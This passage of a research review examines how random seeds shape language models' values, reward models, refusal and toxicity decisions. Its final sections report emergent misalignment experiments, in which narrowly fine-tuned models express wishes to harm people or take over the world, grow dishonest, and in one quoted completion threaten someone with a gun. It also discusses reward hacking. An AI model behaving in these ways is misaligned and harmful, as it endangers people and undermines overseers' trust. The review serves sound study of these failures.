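Sellam and colleagues also repeated the pronoun test of gender stereotypes. To check that the differences between models were real, they fine-tuned five of the pretrained models 25 more times each. The average gender correlation was 0.37 for one pretraining seed and 0.57 for another. This difference was statistically significant even after they allowed for the limited number of test sentences (p = 0.009).

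*PolyPythias* suggests a reasonable objection to such results. In its experiments, scores on gender-bias tests also varied a good deal between seeds, but the paper attributes this to small tests with badly written items and doubts that the models differed much in bias. Allowing for the number of sentences does not address their quality. The BERT experiments establish that reruns respond differently to particular sentences, but it is harder to say whether one rerun is more sexist in general. A small set of moral dilemmas would raise the same difficulty.

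### How reruns drift apart and back together

Finding out when models begin to differ requires comparing them during training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) followed the PolyPythias models through pretraining, using five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. These models generate text, so they are more like today's assistants than BERT is.

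The researchers compared the probabilities that two models gave to every possible next token at each of 4,662 points in held-out text. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two sets of probabilities p and q is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all tokens. It is zero if the models agree exactly. For example, if the only options were "right" and "wrong", a model that gave "wrong" a probability of 0.9 would have a divergence of about 0.04 from a model that gave it 0.8, and about 0.37 from one that gave it 0.5. The divergence can therefore be above zero even when both models give the same token the highest probability.

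The models went through four phases:

- **Up to about step 16:** untrained models give nearly equal probability to every token, so they resemble one another.
- **Steps 16 to 256:** the models quickly become more alike as they all learn how common each token is.
- **Steps 256 to 2,000:** the models start to use context, and they move sharply apart.
- **After step 2,000:** the models slowly become more alike again. Larger models do so faster, while the smallest end up about as far apart as they began.

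Every model kept getting better at predicting text throughout these phases. During the third phase, the reruns moved closer to the training distribution but further from one another, so improvement on the training task does not guarantee that reruns are converging.

The convergence was also uneven. By the end of training, the models largely agreed about frequent tokens and function words such as "the" and "of", but much less about nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they were further apart than before training. This is roughly what we would expect from underspecification, because text contains millions of examples of how to use "the" and very few of how to use a rare word. However, Fehlauer and colleagues used only a small sample of English text, and next-token probabilities are very different from moral verdicts.

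The late convergence also did little to make the models' answers to questions more consistent across seeds. *PolyPythias* reports that agreement between seeds on multiple-choice science questions and similar tests peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there until the end of training.

### Whether scale weakens the older findings

BERT and the PolyPythias models are tiny by current standards. If larger models converge more, today's models could vary less than the older results indicate. Several experiments suggest that larger models do vary less when the training data imply a definite answer.

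Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested whether ten seeds of each PolyPythias size could learn to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some seeds never learned to do it at the smaller sizes, but all ten did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. On average, the larger models learned it earlier.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) replaced the last layers of two Qwen2.5 models with random weights and continued training them on news articles mixed with multiple-choice exam questions, using 80 seeds for each setting. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored close to zero because it had not learned to answer in the right format, and the other scored at or above the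 25% expected from guessing. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored at least 25%, as did all runs of the smaller model once exam questions exceeded 20% of the data. The seed thus mattered most when the model's size and the share of exam questions were barely sufficient for it to learn the task.

Other evidence suggests that larger models do not always vary less between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of the small and large versions of BERT on a paraphrase task. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points for the small model and 2.24 for the large one. The three Greek reasoning runs by Kirouane and Petrocheilos, whose scores were nearly eight points apart, used a model with 35 billion parameters. Depending on the run, the model never gave its answer in the requested form on 3% to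 41% of questions. Yet all three runs reasoned entirely in Greek, as trained. Kirouane and Petrocheilos leave open whether the model's design, which sends each token through only some of its parts, amplifies the effect of the seed.

Using a larger model and more data does not resolve an ambiguity if the data still lack the information needed to settle it. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, give the example of photographs in which birds always appear in nature and cars always appear in cities. A classifier can label every photograph correctly using either the object or the background, and the photographs alone do not show which the developer wanted it to use. Training a larger network on more photographs of the same kind would leave this ambiguity in place unless some of them broke the pattern, for example by showing a bird in a street.

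The older findings probably overstate how much current models vary on ordinary questions, because today's models train on far more text than BERT did and fewer questions are new to them. But there is little reason to think that size alone will make reruns agree where the data support more than one answer. In the refusal experiment by Chang and colleagues, reruns of a 1-billion-parameter model's pretraining produced models that failed on noticeably different prompts, which suggests that safety training does not remove the problem at that size.

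### What the argument predicts for moral verdicts

If this argument holds for moral judgments, reruns should agree on cases that the training data settle and diverge on cases that the data leave open. Almost everything written about torturing people for fun condemns it, so any model that fits the data will condemn it too. Much less text describes anything like the nurse's dilemma about the dying father. Respecting a patient's wishes and letting families say goodbye both have plenty of support in the text, but a model can learn both principles without learning which one should prevail in this case.

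Training data can also fail to determine how a model will judge a new case when two principles give the same verdict on every training example. Suppose that every lie in a training set hurts somebody and is labelled wrong. "Lying is wrong" and "hurting people is wrong" then fit the data equally well, but they give different verdicts on a harmless lie, such as telling a dying friend that his unpublished novel is good. The model from one training run might judge this lie wrong and the model from another might judge it acceptable, just as some BERT runs learned grammar and others learned to look for shared words. Real training data contain plenty of white lies, so this particular ambiguity is unlikely, but less familiar situations could easily produce a similar one.

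A moral question that divides people is not necessarily underspecified by the training data. If half the relevant text approves of an act and half condemns it, base models that fit the text well will give each verdict a probability of about one half, whatever their random seed. Their probabilities will agree closely, even if single sampled answers differ. Familiar controversies such as abortion might therefore produce less variation between base models than an obscure dilemma on which most people, once asked, would agree. Post-training could change this by pushing each model towards a single answer, and the reward models it uses may themselves be underspecified.

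To test the prediction, a researcher would need to decide in advance which cases the data settle. Calling a case settled because the reruns agree on it would make the prediction true by definition. It would be better to count how often similar cases appear in the training corpus, or to add examples that settle a case and check whether new reruns agree more, as Zhao and colleagues' runs did when they were trained on more exam questions. If reruns disagreed about torture as often as about the nurse, the prediction would be wrong.

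Agreement between reruns would not show that a verdict is correct. For example, all 100 of McCoy and colleagues' models failed on passive sentences. If a corpus consistently treats some group of people unfairly, reruns may all learn to do the same, and their agreement will be good evidence about the corpus but none about ethics.

### Gaps in written rules

Some companies publish rules for their models' behaviour, often called a model specification or a constitution, and use them in post-training. Like training data, these rules can leave some cases undecided. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that where principles conflict or are not specific enough, the people and algorithms that rank a model's answers during training have to use discretion. The model is then trained on these rankings, including any arbitrary choices in them.

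Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such cases on a large scale. They drew pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in use, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. One request, which sets social equity against business success, is about whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. The answers in the study are value-laden advice, and few are explicit judgments of right and wrong.

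The researchers collected responses from twelve models and scored each response from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 of the more than 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models did in over 70,000.

Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, using three language models as judges. All five models failed the check in 0.7% of the scenarios where they gave similar answers, and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. The rate was higher even though five different answers give more chances that at least one will comply. When the researchers read the scenarios, they found principles that contradicted each other. For example, the instruction to assume that users have good intentions conflicts with safety rules when someone asks for risky information that might have a legitimate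 use. The three judges often disagreed about what the rules required, with a kappa of 0.42. Difficult scenarios might produce disagreement and violations even under clear rules, but the disagreement among the judges suggests that unclear wording is part of the cause.

The models agree where the guidance is clear and diverge where it is not, which resembles the pattern that underspecification predicts for reruns of a single model. This comparison cannot show how much the seed contributes, because models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI differ in their pretraining data, architecture, post-training and rules, and even the five OpenAI models differ in size and training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in a specification may not be the only cause of the differences they found. To isolate the seed, a company would have to train one model several times, changing only the seed, and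 test each version on the conflicting requests.

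## Reward models retrained with different seeds

Because people cannot judge every answer an assistant produces during reinforcement learning, many developers use scores from a reward model. If the human preference data don't settle a moral question, the reward model's seed may determine which verdict scores higher, and the assistant may then learn to give that verdict. Researchers have shown that reward models vary between seeds, but they tested summaries and helpful answers rather than moral verdicts.

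### How a reward model learns from pairs of answers

Like direct preference optimization, a reward model learns from pairs of answers with the preferred one marked. Developers usually start from an existing language model and replace the part that predicts the next token with a part that outputs a score. They then fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

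probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

In the nurse's dilemma, suppose answer A advises telling the son and answer B advises keeping the secret. If the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the person's choice, so it is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training lowers the average loss, so a choice of B raises B's score and lowers A's.

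Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%, because only the difference matters. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding any constant to a reward model's scores for all answers to a prompt leaves its fit to the data unchanged. A single score therefore means little. If the data contain nothing relevant to the nurse's choice, they do not even determine which of the two answers gets the higher score.

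### How the scores shape an assistant

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, in which the assistant writes n answers and the software returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the assistant's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty, whose strength is usually written λ, discourages the assistant from moving far from its starting point. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the result that this training approximates, which amounts to:

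new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score / λ)

A mild, arbitrary preference in the reward model can become a nearly uniform verdict in the assistant. Suppose the assistant starts out equally likely to give either answer about the nurse, and the reward model prefers telling the son by 1 point. After training, the assistant advises telling him 73% of the time with λ = 1 and more than 99% of the time with λ = 0.2. If another seed had produced a reward model that preferred secrecy by 1 point, the assistant trained with λ = 0.2 would advise telling him less than 1% of the time. Real training only approximates the formula, but λ = 0.2 is realistic, since Eisenstein and colleagues used values from 0.01 to 0.5.

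Developers still train assistants this way. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published post-training recipe, uses one openly available 8-billion-parameter reward model to score the assistant's answers during reinforcement learning. Any developer who downloads the same reward model also gets any chance effects of its training run.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much reward models depend on the seed. They pretrained T5, an older Google language model, five times at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The runs at each size differed only in the seed, which also changed the sample of text that each model saw. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

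The models judged summaries of Reddit posts in one task and the helpfulness of an assistant's replies in another. In the third, they learned from labelled examples, not pairs, to judge whether a summary was faithful to a news article. Validation accuracy hardly varied between seeds. At the largest size, the helpfulness models averaged 69.2% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Across all tasks and sizes, the standard deviation ranged from 0.3 to 1.2 points.

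The models agreed much less when they had to choose the best of several new answers. The table shows how often two of the largest helpfulness models chose the same one:

| Answers to choose from | Different pretraining seeds | Same pretraining seed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.2% | 86.0% | 50% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 74.6% | 25% |
| 8 | 53.6% | 63.5% | 12.5% |
| 16 | 43.6% | 54.7% | 6.3% |
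| 32 | 34.5% | 46.6% | 3.1% |

When choosing the best of 16 answers, reward models from different pretraining seeds disagreed 56% of the time. On Reddit summaries, they also disagreed more than half the time at every size. Sampling noise cannot explain this, because a reward model gives the same text the same score every time, apart from rounding.

Agreement between models did not clearly increase with size. On helpfulness with 16 answers, agreement between models with different pretraining seeds rose only from 40.6% at the smallest size to 43.6% at the largest, while agreement between models with the same pretraining seed fell from 62.0% to 54.7%.

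The disagreements were often about which of several good answers was best. In the same test, the average answer scored 0.59. The answer a reward model chose out of 16 scored an average of 2.10 from that model and 1.82 from models with other pretraining seeds, so about four fifths of the improvement over the average answer remained under the other models' scores. The choice between two good answers hardly matters for a question about gardening, but two equally clear and considerate answers about the nurse could give opposite advice, and a tiny difference in score would then determine the verdict.

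### Why disagreement grows as the assistant improves its score

Choosing the highest-scoring answer favours answers that the reward model overrates. If several answers are equally good and the errors in their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score overstates its quality by about 0.6 on average with two answers and about 1.8 with sixteen. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that, under fairly general conditions, the overstatement grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates.

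When a reward model picks the answer it scores highest, a model trained with another seed gives that answer a lower score on average, because the two models make partly different errors. In the helpfulness experiment, the gap between a model's score for its own choice and the score from models with other pretraining seeds grew from 0.10 when the model chose between two answers to 0.33 when it chose among 32.

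Reinforcement learning adds another problem because it gradually moves the assistant towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Because of underspecification, reward models that agreed on the validation data can disagree on these unfamiliar answers. Eisenstein and colleagues measured this on the Reddit task by sampling five summaries per post every 2,000 training steps and ranking them with each reward model. The correlation between the rankings fell as training went on, especially when the penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining seeds. The assistant was adapting to the particular reward model that trained it, including errors that the other reward models did not share.

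### What averaging several reward models repairs

If reward models make different errors, averaging their scores should cancel some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with ensembles of five reward models. On the Reddit task, they used the largest reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries, then had an even larger reward model compare the picks with ordinary summaries from the same assistant. The picks won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and 90.0% with an ensemble whose members differed in their pretraining seeds.

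The judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. A separate language model, PaLM 2, also preferred the responses chosen by ensembles to those chosen by single models. However, its helpfulness judgments showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble in best-of-n selection.

Averaging cannot remove errors that all the models share. Suppose each of J reward models has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. Afrin and Shihab give the variance of the average error:

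σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With five models and uncorrelated errors, the variance falls to 20% of its original value. If the correlation is 0.5, it falls only to 60%, and adding more models cannot bring it below 50%. Afrin and Shihab also prove that one cannot detect a shared error from the scores alone, because agreement looks the same whether the models are all right or all wrong in the same way. Finding the error requires an outside check on quality.

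Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were formatted as lists, but after reinforcement learning roughly 50% of the model's answers were, even with an ensemble. Training on Reddit summaries doubled their length. Training for factual accuracy made the news summaries shorter and removed many of the numbers, since a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

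An ensemble would probably make moral verdicts more reproducible when most reruns lean the same way. It would help less if the preference data leave the nurse's question so open that reruns are equally likely to lean either way. The average of five reward models would lean less strongly than a typical single model, but another five seeds could reverse it. Reinforcement learning with a weak penalty could still turn that small lean into a firm verdict. Averaging would also preserve any prejudice the human raters shared.

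### Ten heads on one frozen model

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma with one scoring layer, or head, on about 50,000 preference pairs. They then froze the rest of the model, added nine more heads and trained all ten on the same pairs. Each head had only 2,048 weights.

The ten scores for a given answer typically had a variance between 3 and 14, or a standard deviation of about 1.7 to 3.7 points. Reward scales are arbitrary, so these figures alone don't show whether the variation is large. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested five reward models on sentences that differed only in a pronoun. The average size of the gap between the "he" and "she" versions, measured by occupation, was 0.002 points in one model and 27 in another, mostly because the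 models use different scales. A standard deviation of 3 points matters much more if good and bad answers are usually 1 point apart than if they are 30 points apart.

Banerjee and colleagues also found that the difference in score between the preferred and the rejected answer varied between heads, so the heads' scores differed by more than a constant offset. These variances do not measure how often the heads preferred opposite answers, which is what matters for a moral verdict. If one head's scores were exactly double another's, for example, the differences would vary even though the two heads ranked every pair identically.

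Much of the variance may also come from the heads' random starting weights rather than from what they learned. The heads were trained for 2,060 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, so the optimizer could move each weight by only about 0.02 in total. Starting weights are often about that large, so the final scores may still partly reflect them.

The same study offers more direct evidence that optimizing against uncertain rewards is unreliable. Banerjee and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, eighty times using the ten heads' average score, then scored the results with a larger reward model. In 29% of the runs, GPT-2 ended up no better than before. This fell to 5% when the training penalised changes more heavily on answers where the heads disagreed. On a moral question, such a penalty would tend to preserve the assistant's verdict from before reinforcement learning,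 but that verdict could itself depend on an earlier seed.

### Values that reward models inherit

Reward models also take on some values from the language models they start from. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading open reward models built on either Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3. They used 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score words from dictionaries that psychologists use to study values. These included words about agency (individual goals and ability), such as "success", and words about communion (relationships with other people), such as "love".

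When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when they were asked for the worst thing. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were between 0.40 and 0.43, meaning that the averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations, which is usually considered small to medium. Both groups still placed more communion words than agency words in the top 10, with averages of 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models and 3.67 and 2.33 for the Llama-based ones.

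The researchers also found differences on explicitly moral words. When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, only the difference on care clearly reversed. The differences on authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may partly reflect how the models score those words in any context.

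The ten models also differed in their training data and methods, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models with identical data and settings. The gap between agency and communion was widest at the start and narrowed during training, but it never closed with about 77,000 preference pairs, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000. When they started from Alibaba's Qwen, the gap with Llama persisted even with the most data they tried. They cite a similar persistent effect of the base model in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025), which combined two base models with two feedback datasets and two training algorithms.

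Christian and colleagues kept the seed fixed, so their experiment shows an effect of the base model and not of chance in reward-model training. Reward models retrained from the same base model would therefore probably share its leanings, whatever their fine-tuning seeds. If they all preferred the same answer about the nurse, the preference might come from the base model's pretraining and not from the people who compared the answers.

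### From summaries to moral verdicts

The closest evidence on moral judgments comes from comparing different reward models rather than retrained copies of one model. Ghazaryan and Dönmez gave five reward models pairs of short stories in which a character either follows or breaks a social norm. The models scored the norm-following version higher in 88.0% to 95.1% of pairs, so any two models must have agreed on at least 78% of the pairs. These stories have a clearly expected answer, and even underspecified models should be this accurate when the training data determine the answer.

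The five models differed more on the pronoun test. One scored the male version higher in about 73% of pairs, and another scored the female version higher in about 65%. Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that such preferences are largely specific to individual training runs. They may be right, but the models also differed in base model, preference data and training method, so the comparison cannot establish this. Adding an explicit instruction to the prompt changed 9% to 32% of the individual choices, so some of the variation came from the format of the test.

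Evidence on social and political opinions has the same limitation. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with the opinions of people in two datasets. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models' overall match with the respondents in one dataset ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. In the other, which used American opinion surveys, the models were fairly consistent about which demographic groups they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Different reward models can thus share a bias towards the same groups, which an ensemble of them would not remove.

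The reruns by Eisenstein and colleagues show that the random seed can affect which answers a reward model prefers, and that an assistant adapts to those preferences. They do not show how often a different seed reverses a moral verdict. The effect could be smaller in current systems if developers use more preference data or combine several sources of reward. It could also be larger on moral dilemmas than on summaries, because people comparing answers to a dilemma may disagree, which gives the reward model a weaker training signal.

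A direct test would take fairly little compute, because Eisenstein and colleagues released all fifteen of their pretrained models. A researcher could fine-tune them with several seeds on ordinary preference data, then have them score pairs of equally long and well-written answers that give opposite verdicts. Counting how often the preferred verdict flips between seeds would measure the effect on reward models. To measure the effect on assistants, the researcher would have to train a separate assistant with each of the reward models that disagreed, using the same starting point each time. If all the assistants gave the same advice about the nurse, the reward model's seed would not have determined their verdict.

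## Fine-tuning repeated with only the seed changed

Because fine-tuning takes fairly little compute, researchers can repeat it many times from the same pretrained model, changing only the seed. These experiments have covered the labelling of offensive comments, answers to harmful requests, broad misconduct after narrow training, and predicted survey answers. A search found none that reports moral verdicts for each seed, so the evidence on cases like the nurse's is indirect.

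### Unequal treatment of groups

Developers build toxicity classifiers by fine-tuning language models to label comments as toxic or harmless. "Toxic" usually means rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Choosing the label is a value judgment, though a much simpler one than deciding a moral dilemma.

In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned 14 pretrained models on two collections of online comments. The seed determined which examples went into each batch and the starting weights of the last layers, which produce the label. They compared each classifier's errors on comments that mention a sensitive topic, such as religion, with its errors on other comments. The fairness gap is the larger of two differences between these groups, one in the share of toxic comments caught and the other in the share of harmless comments wrongly flagged.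 For example, if a classifier catches 80% of toxic comments that mention religion and 90% of other toxic comments, the first difference is 0.10. If it also wrongly flags 25% of harmless comments that mention religion and 5% of other harmless comments, the second difference is 0.20, so the fairness gap is 0.20.

One model, DeBERTa-large, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on toxic and on harmless comments) between 0.79 and 0.80 across seeds, but its fairness gap for religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. A developer who chose among these runs by accuracy could have picked one of the fairest classifiers in the study or one of the least fair.

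That result comes from HateXplain, a fairly small set of social media posts. On a much larger set of comments on news articles, the gap varied by 0.05 at most. The HateXplain runs were all tested on the same posts, so they did treat those posts differently, but a small test set can exaggerate how much they would differ in general. The models are also old and small, with at most 400 million parameters. Within that range, larger models had only slightly smaller gaps (correlations of −0.36 and −0.19).

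### Arbitrary decisions in content moderation

In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) counted how many individual decisions depend on the seed, which a fairness gap does not show. They fine-tuned one toxicity classifier 40 times on the ToxiGen dataset, changing the order of the examples and the starting weights of the layer that outputs the label. They discarded five runs that were clearly less accurate than a published classifier with the same design and data. The other 35 were about equally accurate.

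At least two of the 35 classifiers gave conflicting decisions on 34.2% of the test texts. This figure is high partly because there were so many runs, and one differing decision is enough to make a text contested. On average, two runs disagreed on only 8.3% of texts. These figures imply that the contested texts had about as much disagreement as a split of 5 classifiers against 30 would produce. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another classifier and dataset, keeping 16 of 20 runs, 23.9% of texts received conflicting decisions and two runs disagreed on an average of 6.9%.

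Three of the four test sets came from sources other than ToxiGen. The published classifier was right on 83% of the ToxiGen texts but only 58% to 68% of the others. Disagreement between runs rose much less, from 6.8% on ToxiGen to between 8.4% and 8.7% on the other three sets, so the runs must have made many of the same mistakes.

Gomez and colleagues also found that the classifiers disagreed more often on texts that human annotators had disagreed about, but still gave conflicting decisions on some texts that every annotator had labelled the same way. Changing the seed produced conflicting decisions on about 35% of texts attacking LGBTQ people, compared with about 30% of texts attacking women or men.

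Gomez and colleagues compare such a classifier to a judge who flips a coin, and argue that restrictions on speech should follow from a rule even if random restrictions would produce no more errors. Human moderators also disagree, which is a fair defense of the classifier on borderline texts but not on texts where the annotators were unanimous. A majority vote among several reruns would probably remove much of the arbitrariness, because on most contested texts only a few runs seem to have differed from the rest, but it would not correct mistakes that the runs share. A search for similar studies of newer moderation models found none from 2025 or 2026.

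### The order of examples and the starting weights

In both toxicity studies, the seed changed both the order of the examples and some starting weights. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, separated the two. They trained small networks, not language models, on tasks such as predicting a person's income from census data, and measured how much each network's errors differed between women and men. They did 50 runs with both factors varying, 50 with only the starting weights varying and 50 with only the order varying.

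Changing only the order of the training data produced about as much variation in fairness as changing both the order and the starting weights, while changing only the starting weights produced far less. When the order was the same, networks with different starting weights became fairer and less fair at the same points in training, with an average correlation of about 0.94. Overall performance varied much less than fairness.

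This seems to happen because the most recent training examples have a strong influence on the network. Its fairness changed considerably from one pass through the data to the next, and its predictions for under-represented groups were the least stable. Ganesh and colleagues could make a network fairer or less fair with a single pass through the data in a specially chosen order, with little loss in overall performance. They suggest measuring how much fairness varies between passes late in a single run, which takes less compute than repeating the run.

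Dodge and colleagues, by contrast, found that starting weights and data order contributed about equally to variation in BERT's test scores, but they measured accuracy instead of fairness. Ganesh and colleagues trained their networks for 300 passes through the data, which may have erased most of the effect of the starting weights. Developers fine-tune language models for only a few passes and often make the updates smaller towards the end, so either starting weights or data order could matter more for an assistant's moral judgments. A search found no study that separates their effects on a language model's values.

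### Harmful answers after harmless training

Fine-tuning an assistant on ordinary, harmless data can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how much this effect depends on the seed. They used LoRA to fine-tune a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two general question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, in versions without safety-related questions. They trained five models for each combination of model and dataset, saving a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. This produced 100 checkpoints, and a further experiment with Llama added 50.

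The researchers gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and had another language model judge whether the checkpoint fulfilled them. The harmfulness score is the share of requests fulfilled. After four passes through Dolly, the score for Llama was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. The second model fulfilled about 40 more requests, although both had trained on the same harmless data.

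Part of that gap may be noise. Some of the tests sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, and repeating them changed even a single model's score. If every request had a 78% chance of getting a harmful answer, the scores of five identical models would typically span about 4.6 points from sampling alone. The nine-point gap was also the widest that Fraser and colleagues found. But scores still differed between seeds at temperature 0, where the variation came from training. The harmfulness scores do not measure whether the five models were equally good at ordinary tasks, so this evidence for underspecification is weaker than that from the toxicity classifiers.

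Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful for every combination of model and dataset, and this main conclusion did not depend on the seed. Smaller effects were less reliable. For example, Llama's average harmfulness was higher at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who tested only one fine-tuned model might have concluded the opposite.

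The content of the answers mattered much more than the seed. In a further experiment, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the human-written answers with Llama's own. Llama was much less harmful after fine-tuning on its own answers than on the human-written ones, even though neither set of answers was harmful.

These results concern compliance, not moral judgment. A model that explains how to pick a neighbour's lock might still judge burglary to be wrong if asked.

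### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The resulting model also behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, sometimes expressing a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misconduct that appears after training on a narrow task. A copy trained on secure code did not develop it.

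Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They used two seeds for every model except one, for which they report only one result. Each trained model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is best. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the one trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and killing them.

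The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code model scored than the secure-code model, for the five open models with a significant drop on at least one seed:

| Model | Parameters | Drop with seed 100 | Drop with seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
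| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only the first two models, 2 of the 12, showed the effect on both seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein call it inconsistent in the other three, but this may overstate the role of chance, because all five models scored lower on both seeds. Llama-3.1-70B just missed the usual significance threshold on seed 100 (p = 0.051), which implies a standard error of about 0.5 points. If the result on the other seed had a similar error, the two differ by only about 1.5 standard errors, which is not enough to show that the seed made a difference.

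The seed may also have affected when misconduct appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints during the roughly 40 training steps. With one seed, the last checkpoint at which Qwen3-235B showed no significant misalignment was at step 24, when it had learned 97% of the coding task. With the other seed, it was at step 12, when the model had learned 75%. The researchers recommend stopping training before misconduct appears, but a developer who chose step 24 based on the first run would have got a misaligned model from the second.

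The two runs of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base differed even more on a test of truthfulness. With one seed, the model's answers became less truthful only after it had completely learned the coding task, while with the other, they began to do so when it had learned about 6% of the task. Two seeds are too few to tell whether this difference is typical, but if it is, the seed can affect whether a model learns only to write bad code or also learns to be dishonest more generally.

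Reruns varied less when the training data were closer to the test questions. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 did significantly worse on the unfinished sentences. Bad medical advice is directly about harming people, while insecure code is only loosely connected to betrayal or power. This fits the prediction from underspecification that reruns vary most where the training data least constrain the model's behavior.

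Small features of the data can also produce misleading results. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of safe advice, and then stayed aligned even when trained on risky advice again. They found that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they made the lengths similar, training on risky advice misaligned the recovered model again.

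Reruns with new seeds would probably not have exposed this mistake, because every rerun would have used the same long safe answers and might well have shown the same false recovery. Changing the seed helps rule out chance, but it does not show which feature of the data caused an effect. Rao and colleagues tested only one base model, so answer length may matter less in others.

If emergent misalignment were strongly underspecified, there should be pairs of runs that learn the narrow task equally well but differ in their general behaviour. To look for such pairs, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, repeatedly fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, changing the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the weight updates are at each stage of training. They then checked for pairs in which one run had both a lower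 training loss and better general alignment than the other.

They found no strong example. The largest such difference in alignment was small, and it shrank as they added more test questions, which suggests that much of it was noise. In most of their experiments, the lower the training loss, the more misaligned the model became. For this model and dataset, a run's average misconduct seems to have depended mostly on how well it had learned the bad advice.

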